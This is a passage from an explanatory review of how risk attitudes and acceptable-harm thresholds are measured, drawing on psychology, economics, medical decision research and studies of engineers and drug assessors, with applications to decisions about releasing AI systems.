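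Weber and colleagues found that perceptions explained much of what looked like a difference in attitude. Men and women differed in how likely they were to take risks, and the same person's likelihood varied across domains. Both differences were associated more with perceived risks and benefits than with b, the measure of attitude. Weber and colleagues also cite research that found entrepreneurs differed from other people in being too optimistic about the risks, not in having a greater taste for risk.

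Ratings of perceived risk also have problems. A person who dislikes an activity may call it risky to justify avoiding it, in which case the rating would reflect their attitude instead of their perception. People can also use "risky" to mean either that harm is likely or that it would be severe. And perceptions can be wrong. In *The Relevance of Subjective Benefits in Risky Choice Across ten Domains*, Jarecki and Wilke compared the beliefs of 226 participants with statistics on real activities and found that people did not rank the costs and benefits accurately. Researchers therefore can't substitute the true risk of an activity for the risk a person perceives.

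### Do the methods agree?

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used 39 measures to assess 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were questionnaire measures of how people described their own attitudes or tendencies. Nine came from behavioural tasks such as gambles, mostly for real money. The other eight asked about risky habits such as smoking, drug use and gambling. If all 39 measured the same attitude, people who scored as more risk-seeking on one should usually have done so on the others.

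| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-descriptions with each other | 0.20 |
| Risky habits with each other | 0.18 |
| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 |
| Self-descriptions with risky habits | 0.13 |
| Self-descriptions with behavioural tasks | 0.06 |
| Risky habits with behavioural tasks | 0.03 |

These correlations are very low. Suppose a researcher splits people into a bolder half and a more cautious half, first by self-description and then by a behavioural task. With a correlation of 0.06, about 52% of people would be in the same half both times, compared with 50% by chance.

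The behavioural tasks were also less stable. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their two sets of results correlated at 0.68 on average for self-descriptions and 0.65 for habits, but only 0.46 for behavioural tasks. Frey and colleagues also calculated a general score from what the measures had in common, and this score correlated at 0.85 over the six months. But it accounted for only about a fifth of the total variation in the measures, and for almost none of the variation in the behavioural tasks.

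Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, compared six behavioural methods in the same 1,507 people. In one, participants earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. In another, they turn over cards, some of which cost them money. Whether people counted as risk-averse depended on the method. None of the participants counted as risk-seeking on the balloon task, compared with 24% on the Holt and Laury list and 79% on the card task. Only 13% fell into the same category on all six methods, and 9% would have if the results had been shuffled at random.

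The methods disagree about how cautious people are, and they agree only weakly about who is more cautious than whom. The correlations between people's ranks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. The highest was between the Holt and Laury list and another set of price lists, which are nearly the same method. Even with that correlation, the two would place only about 61% of people in the same half of the ranking.

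The two papers share their participants, so they aren't independent evidence. But a recent synthesis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, supports the finding on stability with data on 358 measures from many samples. Self-descriptions and reported habits were almost as stable as the major personality traits. Behavioural measures were considerably less stable, even less stable than measures of people's emotions.

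Agreement and stability don't guarantee that a measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Someone could believe for decades that she is a daredevil and be wrong. Frey and colleagues point to research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them. Behavioural tasks correlated with others' descriptions at about 0.1. This makes it harder to dismiss self-descriptions as self-deception. The correlation between self-descriptions and risky habits is weaker evidence that self-descriptions are valid, because people reported their own habits too.

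Gambles have a mixed record of predicting behavior outside the laboratory. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, cite studies that connect common measures of risk aversion with health, financial success and choice of occupation, but also many in which the measures failed to predict what people did.

### Why do they disagree?

Random error is the simplest explanation. People get bored, misread questions and change their minds between similar options, so even two perfect measures of the same attitude would produce somewhat different results. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by dividing the correlation between two measures by the geometric mean of their reliabilities. With the average figures from Frey and colleagues for self-descriptions and behavioural tasks, this gives

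0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.11

so random error alone can't explain the gap. Frey's team made this correction for each pair of measures, and the gap between the behavioural tasks and the other measures remained.

Some people may not understand the tasks. On their first list, 28 of the 212 participants in the Holt and Laury experiment switched to the risky option and later back to the safe one, which makes little sense because the risky option gets steadily better. But Pedroni and colleagues found that skill with numbers did not explain the inconsistencies between methods.

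Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. In behavioural tasks, the relationship varied widely between methods and averaged zero. A task could therefore make AI professionals, who are probably much better with numbers than the general public, look unusually bold or cautious, depending on its design.

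Attitudes may also genuinely differ between domains. In *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) Scale for Adult Populations* (2006), Blais and Weber introduced a shorter version of their scale and found that risk taking varied about seven times as much within each person, across the five domains, as between people. Some of this variation is probably common to everyone, since most people would rather voice an unpopular opinion than ride without a seatbelt. The variation within people doesn't contradict the stable general score that Frey and colleagues found, because a person can be bolder than average overall and still be far more cautious about her health than about her career.

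If domains matter, questions about the relevant domain should predict behaviour better than questions about other domains. In *PDOSPERT*, Guenther, Galizzi and Sanders (2024) estimated that during the COVID-19 pandemic, three quarters of the situations in the standard scale were either impossible or no longer a good measure of risk taking. They wrote a pandemic version and tested it on 1,254 people in the UK. It predicted risky behaviour in the pandemic significantly better than the original.

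But differences between domains can't be the whole explanation, because the behavioural methods all used money and still disagreed with each other. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people partly construct their preferences while answering, using whatever strategy the task encourages. In three of the tasks, the researchers estimated how heavily each person weighed losses compared with gains. The typical participant gave losses 1.36 and 1.64 times the weight of gains in two sets of gambles, but only 0.43 times in the card task. If the same people can appear to weigh losses more heavily than gains in one task and less heavily in another, we can't infer from a single task how a developer would weigh the losses from a release.

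Small payments might also be a cause, because participants may not think hard about a few dollars. Frey and colleagues raise this possibility but note that the self-descriptions were more consistent even though they involved no payment.

### Separating attitude from error

Counting safe choices is accurate only if people answer deliberately. Suppose a very cautious person would make eight safe choices on the Holt and Laury list if she paid attention, but she answers half the questions at random. Random answers produce five safe choices on average, so her expected total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, and she looks much less cautious than she is. A bold person who would make two safe choices, but also answers half the questions at random, has an expected total of 3.5. Someone who answers every question at random tends to look slightly risk-averse, even though her answers don't reflect her attitude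 to risk.

In *Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (2008), the economists Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström explain how to estimate a person's attitude and errors together. The researcher assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher expected utility, but make more mistakes when the options are close. One common version is

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(EU_risky − EU_safe) / μ))

where μ (mu) measures how error-prone the person is. In the fifth row of the list, the risky option is better by 17.5 cents on average. A risk-neutral person with μ = 0.1 chooses it 85% of the time, and one with μ = 1 chooses it only 54% of the time. In the ninth row, where the advantage is about $1.52, even the second person chooses it 82% of the time. A safe choice in the fifth row is therefore weak evidence of risk aversion, while an isolated safe choice in the ninth is more likely to be a slip.

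A computer then searches for the values of γ and μ that make all the person's answers most probable. This method treats inconsistent answers as evidence of error, whereas simply counting choices would make them look like a moderate attitude. It also shows how uncertain the estimate of γ is. Ten choices are rarely enough to estimate both numbers well for one person, so researchers ask many more questions or pool answers from people who are likely to be similar.

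The weakness of joint estimation is that it counts any behaviour the model can't represent as error. If someone consistently makes the choices that Allais described, a model based on expected utility will count some of them as errors, even though they reflect what she wants. A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. When Pedroni and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to three of their tasks, the same person's estimates were still almost unrelated across tasks. Joint estimation can therefore reduce the error within one method, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between methods that measure different things.

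### Coarse answers or precise ones?

Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed these methods to help match AI agents to their users' risk attitudes. They recommend against relying on hypothetical lotteries, which they consider complicated, inconsistent and poor at predicting real choices. They prefer to start with Dohmen's general question and sort people into five broad groups, from extreme risk aversion (0 or 1) to extreme love of risk (9 or 10). An agent could then learn more about its user one domain at a time.

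The evidence mostly supports them on reliability. It also extends beyond the hypothetical choices in their argument, since most of the gambles Frey and colleagues tested involved real money and still produced inconsistent results. So paying AI professionals for their choices would not be enough to make a short set of gambles reliable.

But a developer's answer to the general question is hard to use in a decision about a release. It combines her attitude with her perception of risk, and it may depend on whom she compares herself with. A founder who answers 4 because her friends are all bolder might have answered 8 in a different profession. The general question also doesn't mention harm to others. Weber and colleagues cite research in which managers' attitudes to risk appeared to differ depending on whether their own money or the company's was at stake.

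The most important thing the scale leaves out is how people trade off benefits against harm. In the toy release, the risk-neutral developer would accept a 1.5% chance of harm, but the developer who squares her probabilities would not. Both might rate themselves a 4 on the scale, so their answers would not reveal this disagreement.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest filling this gap by using experts or data to label actions from extremely safe to extremely risky, and then matching the labels to people's answers. For international flights, they propose that an average person should arrive three hours early and an extremely risk-seeking person one hour early. This works fairly well for airports, where most people roughly know what is normal. For AI releases, somebody would have to decide how much danger someone who answers 4 should accept, and would probably rely on their own attitude to risk.

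## How can the level of harm a person would accept be elicited?

A researcher who wants to know what chance of a death a developer would accept has to ask about harm or calculate a limit from something else the developer has revealed.

### From values to a limit

Suppose a release is worth b if all goes well and costs h if it does not, both compared with withholding. If the chance of harm is p, the release is worth (1 − p) × b − p × h on average. A risk-neutral developer deploys when this is above zero, which means when

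p < b / (b + h)

With b = 1 and h = 999, her limit is 1 in 1,000. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so a release with ten times the benefit and ten times the harm has the same limit.

The formula also works backwards. If a person will accept harm up to a probability of p, the implied ratio of loss to benefit is

h / b = (1 − p) / p

Medical researchers can infer how bad a patient considers one harm relative to another from the level of risk at which he would choose a procedure. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. A threshold of 5% would imply a ratio of 19, and a threshold of one in a million a ratio of 999,999.

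Comparing how bad a person says a disaster would be with the highest probability of it they would accept is a useful check on their answers. An executive might say that a disaster would be 100 times as bad as the product is good, but insist on a limit of one in a million. For a risk-neutral person, the first answer implies a limit of about one in 100, which is 10,000 times higher. Ordinary risk aversion is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

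A smaller gap is harder to interpret. In the toy release, the harm is 50 times as bad as the benefit is good. But the developer who squares her probabilities sets a limit that implies the harm is about 100 times as bad, so her risk aversion looks like a harsher view of the harm.

### Gambling with health

The standard gamble is the oldest of the medical methods. *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis* describes it as asking a person to choose between staying in a given state of health for life and taking a gamble with a chance of full health and a chance of immediate death. The researcher changes the chance of death until the person finds the two options equally good.

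Suppose a patient with arthritis is indifferent between living with it and taking a treatment that has a 10% chance of killing her and otherwise cures her. If death is worth 0 and full health is worth 1, her current health must be worth 0.9. A cure would add 0.1 and death would take away 0.9, so she treats death as nine times as bad as the cure is good.

A developer could face a similar choice between a restricted release whose results are certain and a full release that either works perfectly or causes a disaster. If she is indifferent between them when the chance of disaster is 1%, the restricted release is worth 0.99 to her on a scale from 0 (disaster) to 1 (perfect success).

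One weakness is that the method always compares a gamble with a certain outcome, and people value certainty for its own sake. A patient who squares her probabilities and values her current health at 0.9 would accept a risk of at most about 5%, because 0.95² is about 0.9. The researcher would record her health as worth 0.95 and underestimate by half how much arthritis bothers her. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) also object that the method takes a long time and is hard for people to understand.

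### Raising the risk until someone refuses

The threshold technique elicits the limit more directly. A respondent chooses between the status quo and an option with an extra benefit and an extra risk. The researcher raises the risk if she takes the risky option, lowers it if she declines, and repeats the question until her answer changes.

For example, an evaluator might approve a release with a 1% chance of a serious accident, reject it at 5% and approve it at 2%. Her limit is between 2% and 5%, so she considers the accident between 19 and 49 times as bad as the benefit is good. More questions would narrow the range.

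Hauber and Coulter (2019), in *Using the Threshold Technique to Elicit Patient Preferences*, reviewed 43 studies that used the technique and illustrated it with an experiment by Devereaux and colleagues on drugs that prevent strokes but can cause severe bleeding. Without treatment, the two-year risk was 12% for a stroke and 3% for a severe bleed. Patients and physicians each answered four sets of questions. The last column of this table is the change in bleeding risk divided by the change in stroke risk, which shows how bad respondents considered a stroke compared with a bleed.

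| Fixed part of the offer | Average limit, in percentage points | Implied badness of a stroke (bleed = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk up 2 points | Stroke risk must fall by 1.8 (patients) or 2.5 (physicians) | 1.1 or 0.8 |
| Bleeding risk up 0.3 points | Stroke risk must fall by 1.3 or 1.6 | 0.2 or 0.2 |
| Stroke risk down 8 points | Bleeding risk may rise by 17.4 or 10.3 | 2.2 or 1.3 |
| Stroke risk down 3 points | Bleeding risk may rise by 14.7 or 6.7 | 4.9 or 2.2 |

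Physicians accepted less bleeding risk than patients in every case, although physicians who treated more people with the condition accepted more. Neither group traded bleeding risk for stroke risk at a constant ratio. Patients accepted 17.4 points of bleeding risk to reduce stroke risk by 8 points. At that ratio, they would have accepted about 6.5 points for a 3-point reduction, but they accepted more than twice that.

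The cost and inconvenience of treatment probably explain part of the second row, where respondents wanted some reward for taking a drug at all. But they can't explain the last row, since a drug that does less good should be even less worth the trouble. One possible reason for that result is that both bleeding questions began with a 25% risk, which may have made a figure like 15% sound moderate. Hauber and Coulter found some evidence that the technique is sensitive to such starting points, but none that it is more sensitive than other techniques.

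### Choosing between whole packages

Researchers can use a discrete choice experiment to infer the level of harm respondents would accept without asking them to state it. Respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once, and the researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature matters. The largest increase in risk that respondents would accept for a given benefit is the increase that would cancel out that benefit.

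Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked 982 members of the British public about treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis. Each person made 15 choices between two treatments and no treatment. The treatments differed in how well they worked, how and how often people took them, and the chances of three kinds of side effect.

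Suppose that, in the model, each percentage point off the risk of arthritis adds 0.04 to an option's value, and each percentage point of risk of serious infection subtracts 0.20. A treatment that cuts the risk of arthritis by 40 points gains 1.6, so the highest acceptable infection risk is 1.6/0.20 = 8%. But the highest infection risk in the actual choices was 5%, so the 8% figure assumes that people would keep trading at the same rate at risks higher than those they were shown.

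The same respondents also completed a threshold exercise. The threshold exercise and the choice experiment gave similar limits for serious infections and other serious side effects, with overlapping confidence intervals. For mild side effects, the limit from the threshold exercise was 32.7 percentage points lower. No choice in the experiment had included a risk of mild side effects above 10%, so the experiment's higher limit must have come from extending the model far beyond the data.

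Two methods can also produce similar averages but different results for the same person. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, used both a choice experiment and a threshold exercise with 249 people considering devices for blocked arteries. The largest increase in five-year mortality they would accept for a lower chance of a repeat procedure averaged 13.0 percentage points in the choice experiment and 13.8 in the threshold exercise. Yet for 48.2% of respondents, the two limits differed by more than 2 points. Either method might be adequate for describing a profession, but a company that wanted to know one executive's limit would have little reason to trust a single exercise.

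Limits measured for one harm at a time don't show which combinations of harms a person would accept, either. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that researchers usually calculate each limit with the other risks held fixed, although patients have to accept all the risks together. An AI developer might accept either a 1% chance of a major cyberattack or a 1% chance of a fatal medical error in return for a product's benefits. If each risk alone fully offsets those benefits, she would reject a product that carried both.

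### Rating regret

Tsalatsanis and colleagues wanted something as quick as a rating scale that still captured a trade-off. They ask a doctor to rate two kinds of regret from 0 (none) to 100 (the most she could feel). One is her regret if she failed to give a patient a treatment he needed, and the other is her regret if she gave him a treatment he did not need. The probability of disease at which she should start to treat is

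1 / (1 + regret for failing to treat / regret for needless treatment)

A doctor who answers 60 and 30 considers failing to treat a patient who has the disease twice as bad as treating one who doesn't. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, so she should treat a patient whose chance of having the disease is higher than that.

A developer would rate how much she would regret withholding a system that would have been safe, and how much she would regret releasing one that does harm. If her ratings are 20 and 80, she should release the system when the chance of harm is below 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. This is the formula for a risk-neutral developer with regret in place of benefit and loss, so it works only if her regret is proportional to what is at stake.

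Regret scales that run from 0 to 100 almost certainly can't capture differences between severe harms. A developer who would feel the maximum regret over ten deaths has no higher number left for 10,000. The scales also can't express a limit on the probability of harm as low as 1 in 1,000, because the most cautious whole-number answers short of zero, 1 and 100, give a limit of 1/101, or about 1%. They were designed for doctors whose patients have a substantial chance of being ill.

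Fear of complaints may also influence a doctor's regret. Her answers could then predict her decisions well but poorly reflect how bad she thinks the outcomes are for the patient.

### One large accident or many small ones?

The methods described so far mostly concern harm to one patient. An AI system can harm many people at once, and it isn't obvious how a limit set for one death should change when an accident could cause 1,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people together causes one death on average, as do separate 1 in 1,000 risks to each of them. Someone who prefers the separate risks is catastrophe-averse, meaning she prefers, for the same expected number of deaths, that they be less bunched together.

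Either preference can make sense. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, observe that the American president and vice president do not fly together, because losing both at once would be much worse than losing either. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they divide up. Schelling thought they should fly together, so that nobody would survive to mourn the others.

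In surveys, people mostly lean towards the option with the larger possible accident, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results, of which 13 show this pattern, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In a 1983 study by Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70% of people chose the gamble in every version.

Many of these surveys, however, compared a gamble with a sure number of deaths. People often gamble to escape a sure loss, as they do in the disease problem, and this could make them look indifferent to catastrophe. A fairer test makes both options uncertain. Five of the listed results come from such questions, and in four of them people still leaned towards the option with the larger possible accident. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) found no aversion to larger accidents among lay people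 or hazard experts when 1 to 100 lives were at stake.

The exception is the study whose participants most resemble AI executives. In *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991) surveyed 23 decision-makers around Lyon about industrial accidents with 10 to 1,000 deaths and found them strongly averse to catastrophes. The sample is tiny, but it included most of the people who made decisions about such hazards in the area. Perhaps officials give disasters extra weight because they would have to answer for them, unlike experts who only advise, but one survey from 1991 can't establish that.

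The choice of alternatives may also affect the answers. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population with independent risks to everybody that would kill one person on average. A majority showed catastrophe aversion, accepting the certain death to avoid the chance of several. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to gamble when lives are at stake.

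Catastrophe aversion can greatly lower a person's limit. Suppose a release will save 10 lives if it goes well and kill 1,000 people if it does not. A risk-neutral developer who counts every life equally has a limit of 10/1,010, or about 1%. If she instead counts N deaths in one accident as N^1.2, the 1,000 deaths count as about 3,980, and her limit falls to about 0.25%.

The survey results are weak evidence of how much harm people would accept in the worst AI scenarios. Most of the questions put fewer than 1,000 people at risk, all the choices were hypothetical, and few respondents had ever had to weigh risks as a government does. Answers also depend on what people have just read. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara showed people different patterns of death tolls before giving them the disease problem, and the patterns changed their choices. An AI evaluator who has just read about small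 incidents might give a different limit from one who has just read about pandemics.

### Calculating the limit from curvature

Instead of asking about harm, a researcher could measure how sharply a person's utility function curves and calculate the limit from that. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows what such a calculation implies for the most extreme harm. Without advanced AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With it, growth rises to 10%, but there is a one-time chance that the technology kills everyone. A planner who values death at zero should adopt the technology if the chance of extinction is below

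1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

This is again b/(b + h), where the benefit b is the difference in value between the two futures and the loss h is the whole value of the future without AI.

Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, that 1% of people die each year, and that the planner discounts the future by a further 1% a year. When γ, the curvature parameter, is 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of current consumption for each person alive at the start. Growth of 10% raises this to about 342, so the cut-off is 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 350, because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, and people near that ceiling have much more to lose than to gain.

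These are the highest chances of extinction the planner would accept:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the first column, the cut-off falls from about one in three to one in fifty as γ rises from 1.01 to 3. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks "What risk are you willing to take: 1%? 10%?" and wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk-averse.

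Curvature matters much less if AI also halves the death rate. The benefit of longer lives, unlike that of extra consumption, is not capped, so the cut-off stays above 25% even when γ is 3. People asked in a survey what chance of extinction they would accept "for the benefits of AI" will therefore give very different answers depending on whether they imagine cheaper goods or a cure for cancer, even if their attitudes to risk are the same.

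The calculation is also far too sensitive to γ to use a value measured with small gambles. Someone who makes six safe choices on the Holt and Laury list has a γ of around 0.5 and counts as risk-averse. In Jones's model, consumption growth of 10% would then raise the utility from consumption by 5% a year, while the death and discount rates together shrink it by only 2%. The future with AI would have infinite value, so the model implies that this mildly cautious person should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty, which hardly anyone would agree to if asked directly.

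The model's other assumptions can matter as much as γ. Jones notes that it treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of people dying, and that the cut-offs would be lower if it counted extinction as worse, as many people do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that the paper "massively overvalues options that risk extinction" for a similar reason. In the later model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a seemingly negligible long-run risk of extinction, especially when AI makes growth fast and the planner is patient.

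Asking people directly how much harm they would accept avoids these assumptions, because their answers already combine their values with their attitudes to risk. A direct limit is the better starting point for a decision about a particular release. Jones's figures are more useful for showing people how much harm their stated values imply they should accept, and they may well then want to change either those values or their limit.

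### Answers that ignore the numbers

Direct questions fail when people do not respond to the numbers in them. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and many treat both as "very unlikely". In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked what people would pay to reduce risks to their health. The amounts usually rose much less than in proportion to the reduction in risk. The same problem arises when people are asked what risk they would accept. Someone who treats those two probabilities as the same could give either as an answer, and the implied ratio of loss to benefit would differ tenfold, which makes it almost meaningless.

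Some people treat a small enough probability as zero. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, compared a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain loss of 200 people, which is the same expected number of deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the larger disaster, but feared that governments would often put it last because people neglect such unlikely harms.

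People also respond weakly to the number of victims. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Saving 9,000 people no longer seemed enough to justify the same grant when they were a small part of a larger total.

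Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 people, and gives the same limit when the accident would kill 1,000. If the benefits are the same, her answers imply that each death in the larger accident matters a hundredth as much. More likely, she picked a probability that sounded responsible and ignored the death toll. This could also explain some of the survey results on catastrophes. If 1,000 deaths feel only slightly worse than 100, a chance of 1,000 deaths will seem better than a ten times greater chance of 100.

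### People who refuse to trade

Some respondents will not accept any chance of a death, whatever the benefit. Almost a quarter of Ritov and Baron's students, for example, refused a vaccine that could kill. A respondent who refuses may find every chance of a death unacceptable, but she may also be protesting against the question, or be willing to accept only a chance smaller than the lowest one offered.

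Veldwijk and colleagues asked people who refused the lowest risk offered whether they would accept any risk at all. A yes shows that the lowest risk offered was too high, but a no is not conclusive, because people sometimes abandon a principle they have just called absolute. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people would often give up such principles if the harm was small and unlikely enough compared with the benefit. An evaluator who says that no risk of death is acceptable may also have recently approved hospital software that carries such a risk.

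Leaving out people who refuse any risk makes a group look more willing to accept risk than it is, but including them in an average can be just as misleading. If seven evaluators would accept a risk of up to 1% and three would accept none, the average limit is 0.7%, which none of them holds. A release with a 0.5% chance of causing a death would fall below that average, but the three would still vote against it.

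## What have studies of engineers and drug regulators found?

Most participants in the studies so far had never been responsible for a dangerous product. Engineers often are, as are the medical assessors who review drugs for regulators. A few small studies have measured risk attitudes in both professions.

### A risk scale for engineers

The general domain scale includes questions about activities such as bungee jumping, and the answers may reveal little about how an engineer treats a design flaw. Douglas Van Bossuyt and colleagues therefore wrote an engineering version, E-DOSPERT. They first expected attitudes to divide into four domains, one for each stage of managing a risk (identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating it). *On Measuring Engineering Risk Attitudes* (2011), a conference paper, reports how they tested the scale on engineering undergraduates in Australia and the United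 States. The scale was reliable overall and for identifying and treating risks, but the pattern of answers suggested that four other domains might fit better.

In a journal article with the same title, Van Bossuyt, Dong and colleagues (2013) settled on five domains:

- processes, procedures and practices
- engineering ethics
- training
- product functionality and design
- legal issues

They found that engineers' attitudes differed between these domains, so an engineer who takes chances with a new design may still be careful about legal risks. Because the domains divide risks by type of work and not by who would get hurt, a cautious score on product design could mean that an engineer worries about injuring users, or only that she worries about the product failing.

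*Measuring Risk Attitudes for Strategic Decision-Making in a Collaborative Engineering Design Process* (Avşar, Stern and Grogan, 2022) reports that when Van Bossuyt's team tested six planned domains, the scale was suitably reliable in only two. Random error in an unreliable scale weakens the correlations between scores, so engineers may be more consistent across domains than their answers suggest.

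Van Bossuyt, Hoyle and colleagues (2012), in *Risk attitudes in risk-based design*, converted scores on the scale into utility functions and applied them to a simplified space mission. In some situations, the best choice under these functions differed from the one with the best average outcome. The researchers call their method "aspirational rather than predictive", meaning that it isn't intended to forecast what an engineer will do. They also had to assume how ratings translate into the curvature of a utility function, because ratings only rank people by how cautious they are.

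Avşar and colleagues did test predictions. Their 124 participants first answered eight questions about gambles, worded as choices about a design. In one question, participants stated what chance of earning 40 extra units of experimental money would be as good as an 80% chance of earning 5. A risk-neutral person would answer 10%, which makes both options worth 4 units on average, while a risk-averse person would give a higher number.

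The participants then completed 29 design tasks with a computer partner. Keeping the existing technology always paid 50 units. Switching to a new one paid 60 to 80 if the partner also switched, but the participant risked a lower payment if the partner did not. A model that treated everyone as risk-neutral correctly predicted 62.2% of decisions. Adding the questionnaire answers raised this to 63.3%, or only about 40 more correct predictions out of roughly 3,600.

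Using risk attitudes inferred from the design decisions themselves raised the accuracy to 77.5%. Some of that improvement may come from fitting the model to the same decisions it then predicts. The inferred attitudes may also partly reflect trust, since a participant who expects her partner to cooperate will switch more often and seem more willing to take risks. Similarly, an AI company that releases a system early because it expects rivals to do the same could look reckless.

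### How drug assessors judge a medicine

In *Risk perception of prescription drugs*, Beyer, Fasolo and colleagues (2013) asked 75 medical assessors in nine EU countries to rate 28 drugs. The assessors also read a mock dossier about one drug and rated it on eight dimensions, including risk, benefit, worry and ethical concerns. A statistical model accounted for 54% of the variation in how risky they thought the drug was.

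That figure is less impressive than it seems, because several of the predictors were the same assessors' other ratings of the drug, such as how much it worried them and how acceptable its risks were, and someone who is worried about a drug will naturally rate it as risky. The type of drug and the assessor's gender and experience also contributed to the model.

Beyer and colleagues concluded that senior assessors were more risk-averse than junior ones. But their model predicted how risky assessors thought a drug was, which is closer to a belief about the drug than to an attitude toward risk. A senior assessor may have seen similar drugs go wrong and so have good reason to expect more harm from this one.

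A second study, probably of the same group, measured attitudes separately. Beyer, Fasolo and colleagues (2015), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits predict perceptions of benefits and risks*, gave 75 assessors the general domain scale, including its ratings of perceived risk. Fifty-nine of them then took a personality test and, working alone, rated a drug's risk and benefit from 1 to 7, based on a dossier in their own specialty (heart disease, lung cancer or nerve pain). The researchers had shortened real dossiers and removed details that would identify the drug.

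The researchers argue that their results counter the common view that regulators are risk-averse, because most assessors were "risk neutral" in each domain. However, they counted anyone within one standard deviation of the average score as neutral, which isn't the same as ranking gambles by their average outcome. If they used the assessors' own average, as seems likely, this result was almost guaranteed, because about 68% of any group falls within that range when scores follow a normal curve. The same method would classify most members of a risk-seeking group, such as a skydiving club, as neutral.

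The assessors were also more consistent across domains than the researchers suggest. If assessors' perceptions of risk in different domains were unrelated, about 26 of the 75 should have been unusually cautious in one domain and unusually bold in another, but only 4 were. For willingness to take risks, the expected number with such a mixed profile was about 23, and the actual number was 11. Some people may see the world as more dangerous than others do, or may just tend to pick higher numbers on rating scales.

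### Did risk attitudes predict the ratings?

Willingness to take risks did not significantly predict how risky or beneficial an assessor thought the drug was. The full results in Beyer's doctoral thesis, *The human dimension in the assessment of medicines* (2015), show that other characteristics did. In this table, a positive coefficient means a higher rating.

| Characteristic of the assessor | Rating | Coefficient | p-value |
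|---|---|---|---|
| More conscientious | Benefit | +0.50 | 0.036 |
| Male | Benefit | +0.59 | 0.041 |
| More extraverted | Risk | −0.64 | 0.006 |
| Cautious in some domains, neutral in the rest | Risk | +0.76 | 0.033 |
| Cautious in all five domains | Risk | +2.74 | 0.025 |
| Mixed profile | Risk | +2.73 | 0.005 |

The last three rows describe how risky everyday activities seemed to the assessor. They compare each group with assessors who were bold in some domains and neutral in the rest. The thesis gives no odds ratios and doesn't specify the model's form precisely enough to calculate them, so the coefficients show the direction of each effect better than its size.

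The two largest coefficients are the least reliable because only 2 of the original 75 assessors were cautious in all five domains and only 4 had a mixed profile, and some of them may not have rated a dossier. The assessors rated everyday activities and the drug on similar seven-point scales, so a habit of choosing high numbers could also explain the results for perceived risk.

The personality results could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested five traits against two ratings, and if none of the traits mattered, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one result with p below 0.05. The researchers acknowledge the limits of choosing predictors this way, and they did not check the final model on a new sample. The gender results also conflict, because women saw more benefit than men in many of the 28 drugs in the earlier survey, but men saw more benefit in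 the dossiers.

Assessors who saw more benefit in a drug tended to see less risk in it (a correlation of −0.31). Beyer and colleagues suspect a mental shortcut, in which a generally good impression of a drug makes it seem both more useful and safer. The correlation is weak, and it combines ratings of three drugs, one of which may actually have been worse than the others. If the shortcut is real, an enthusiastic evaluator would overestimate the benefit and underestimate the danger, and both errors would favour release.

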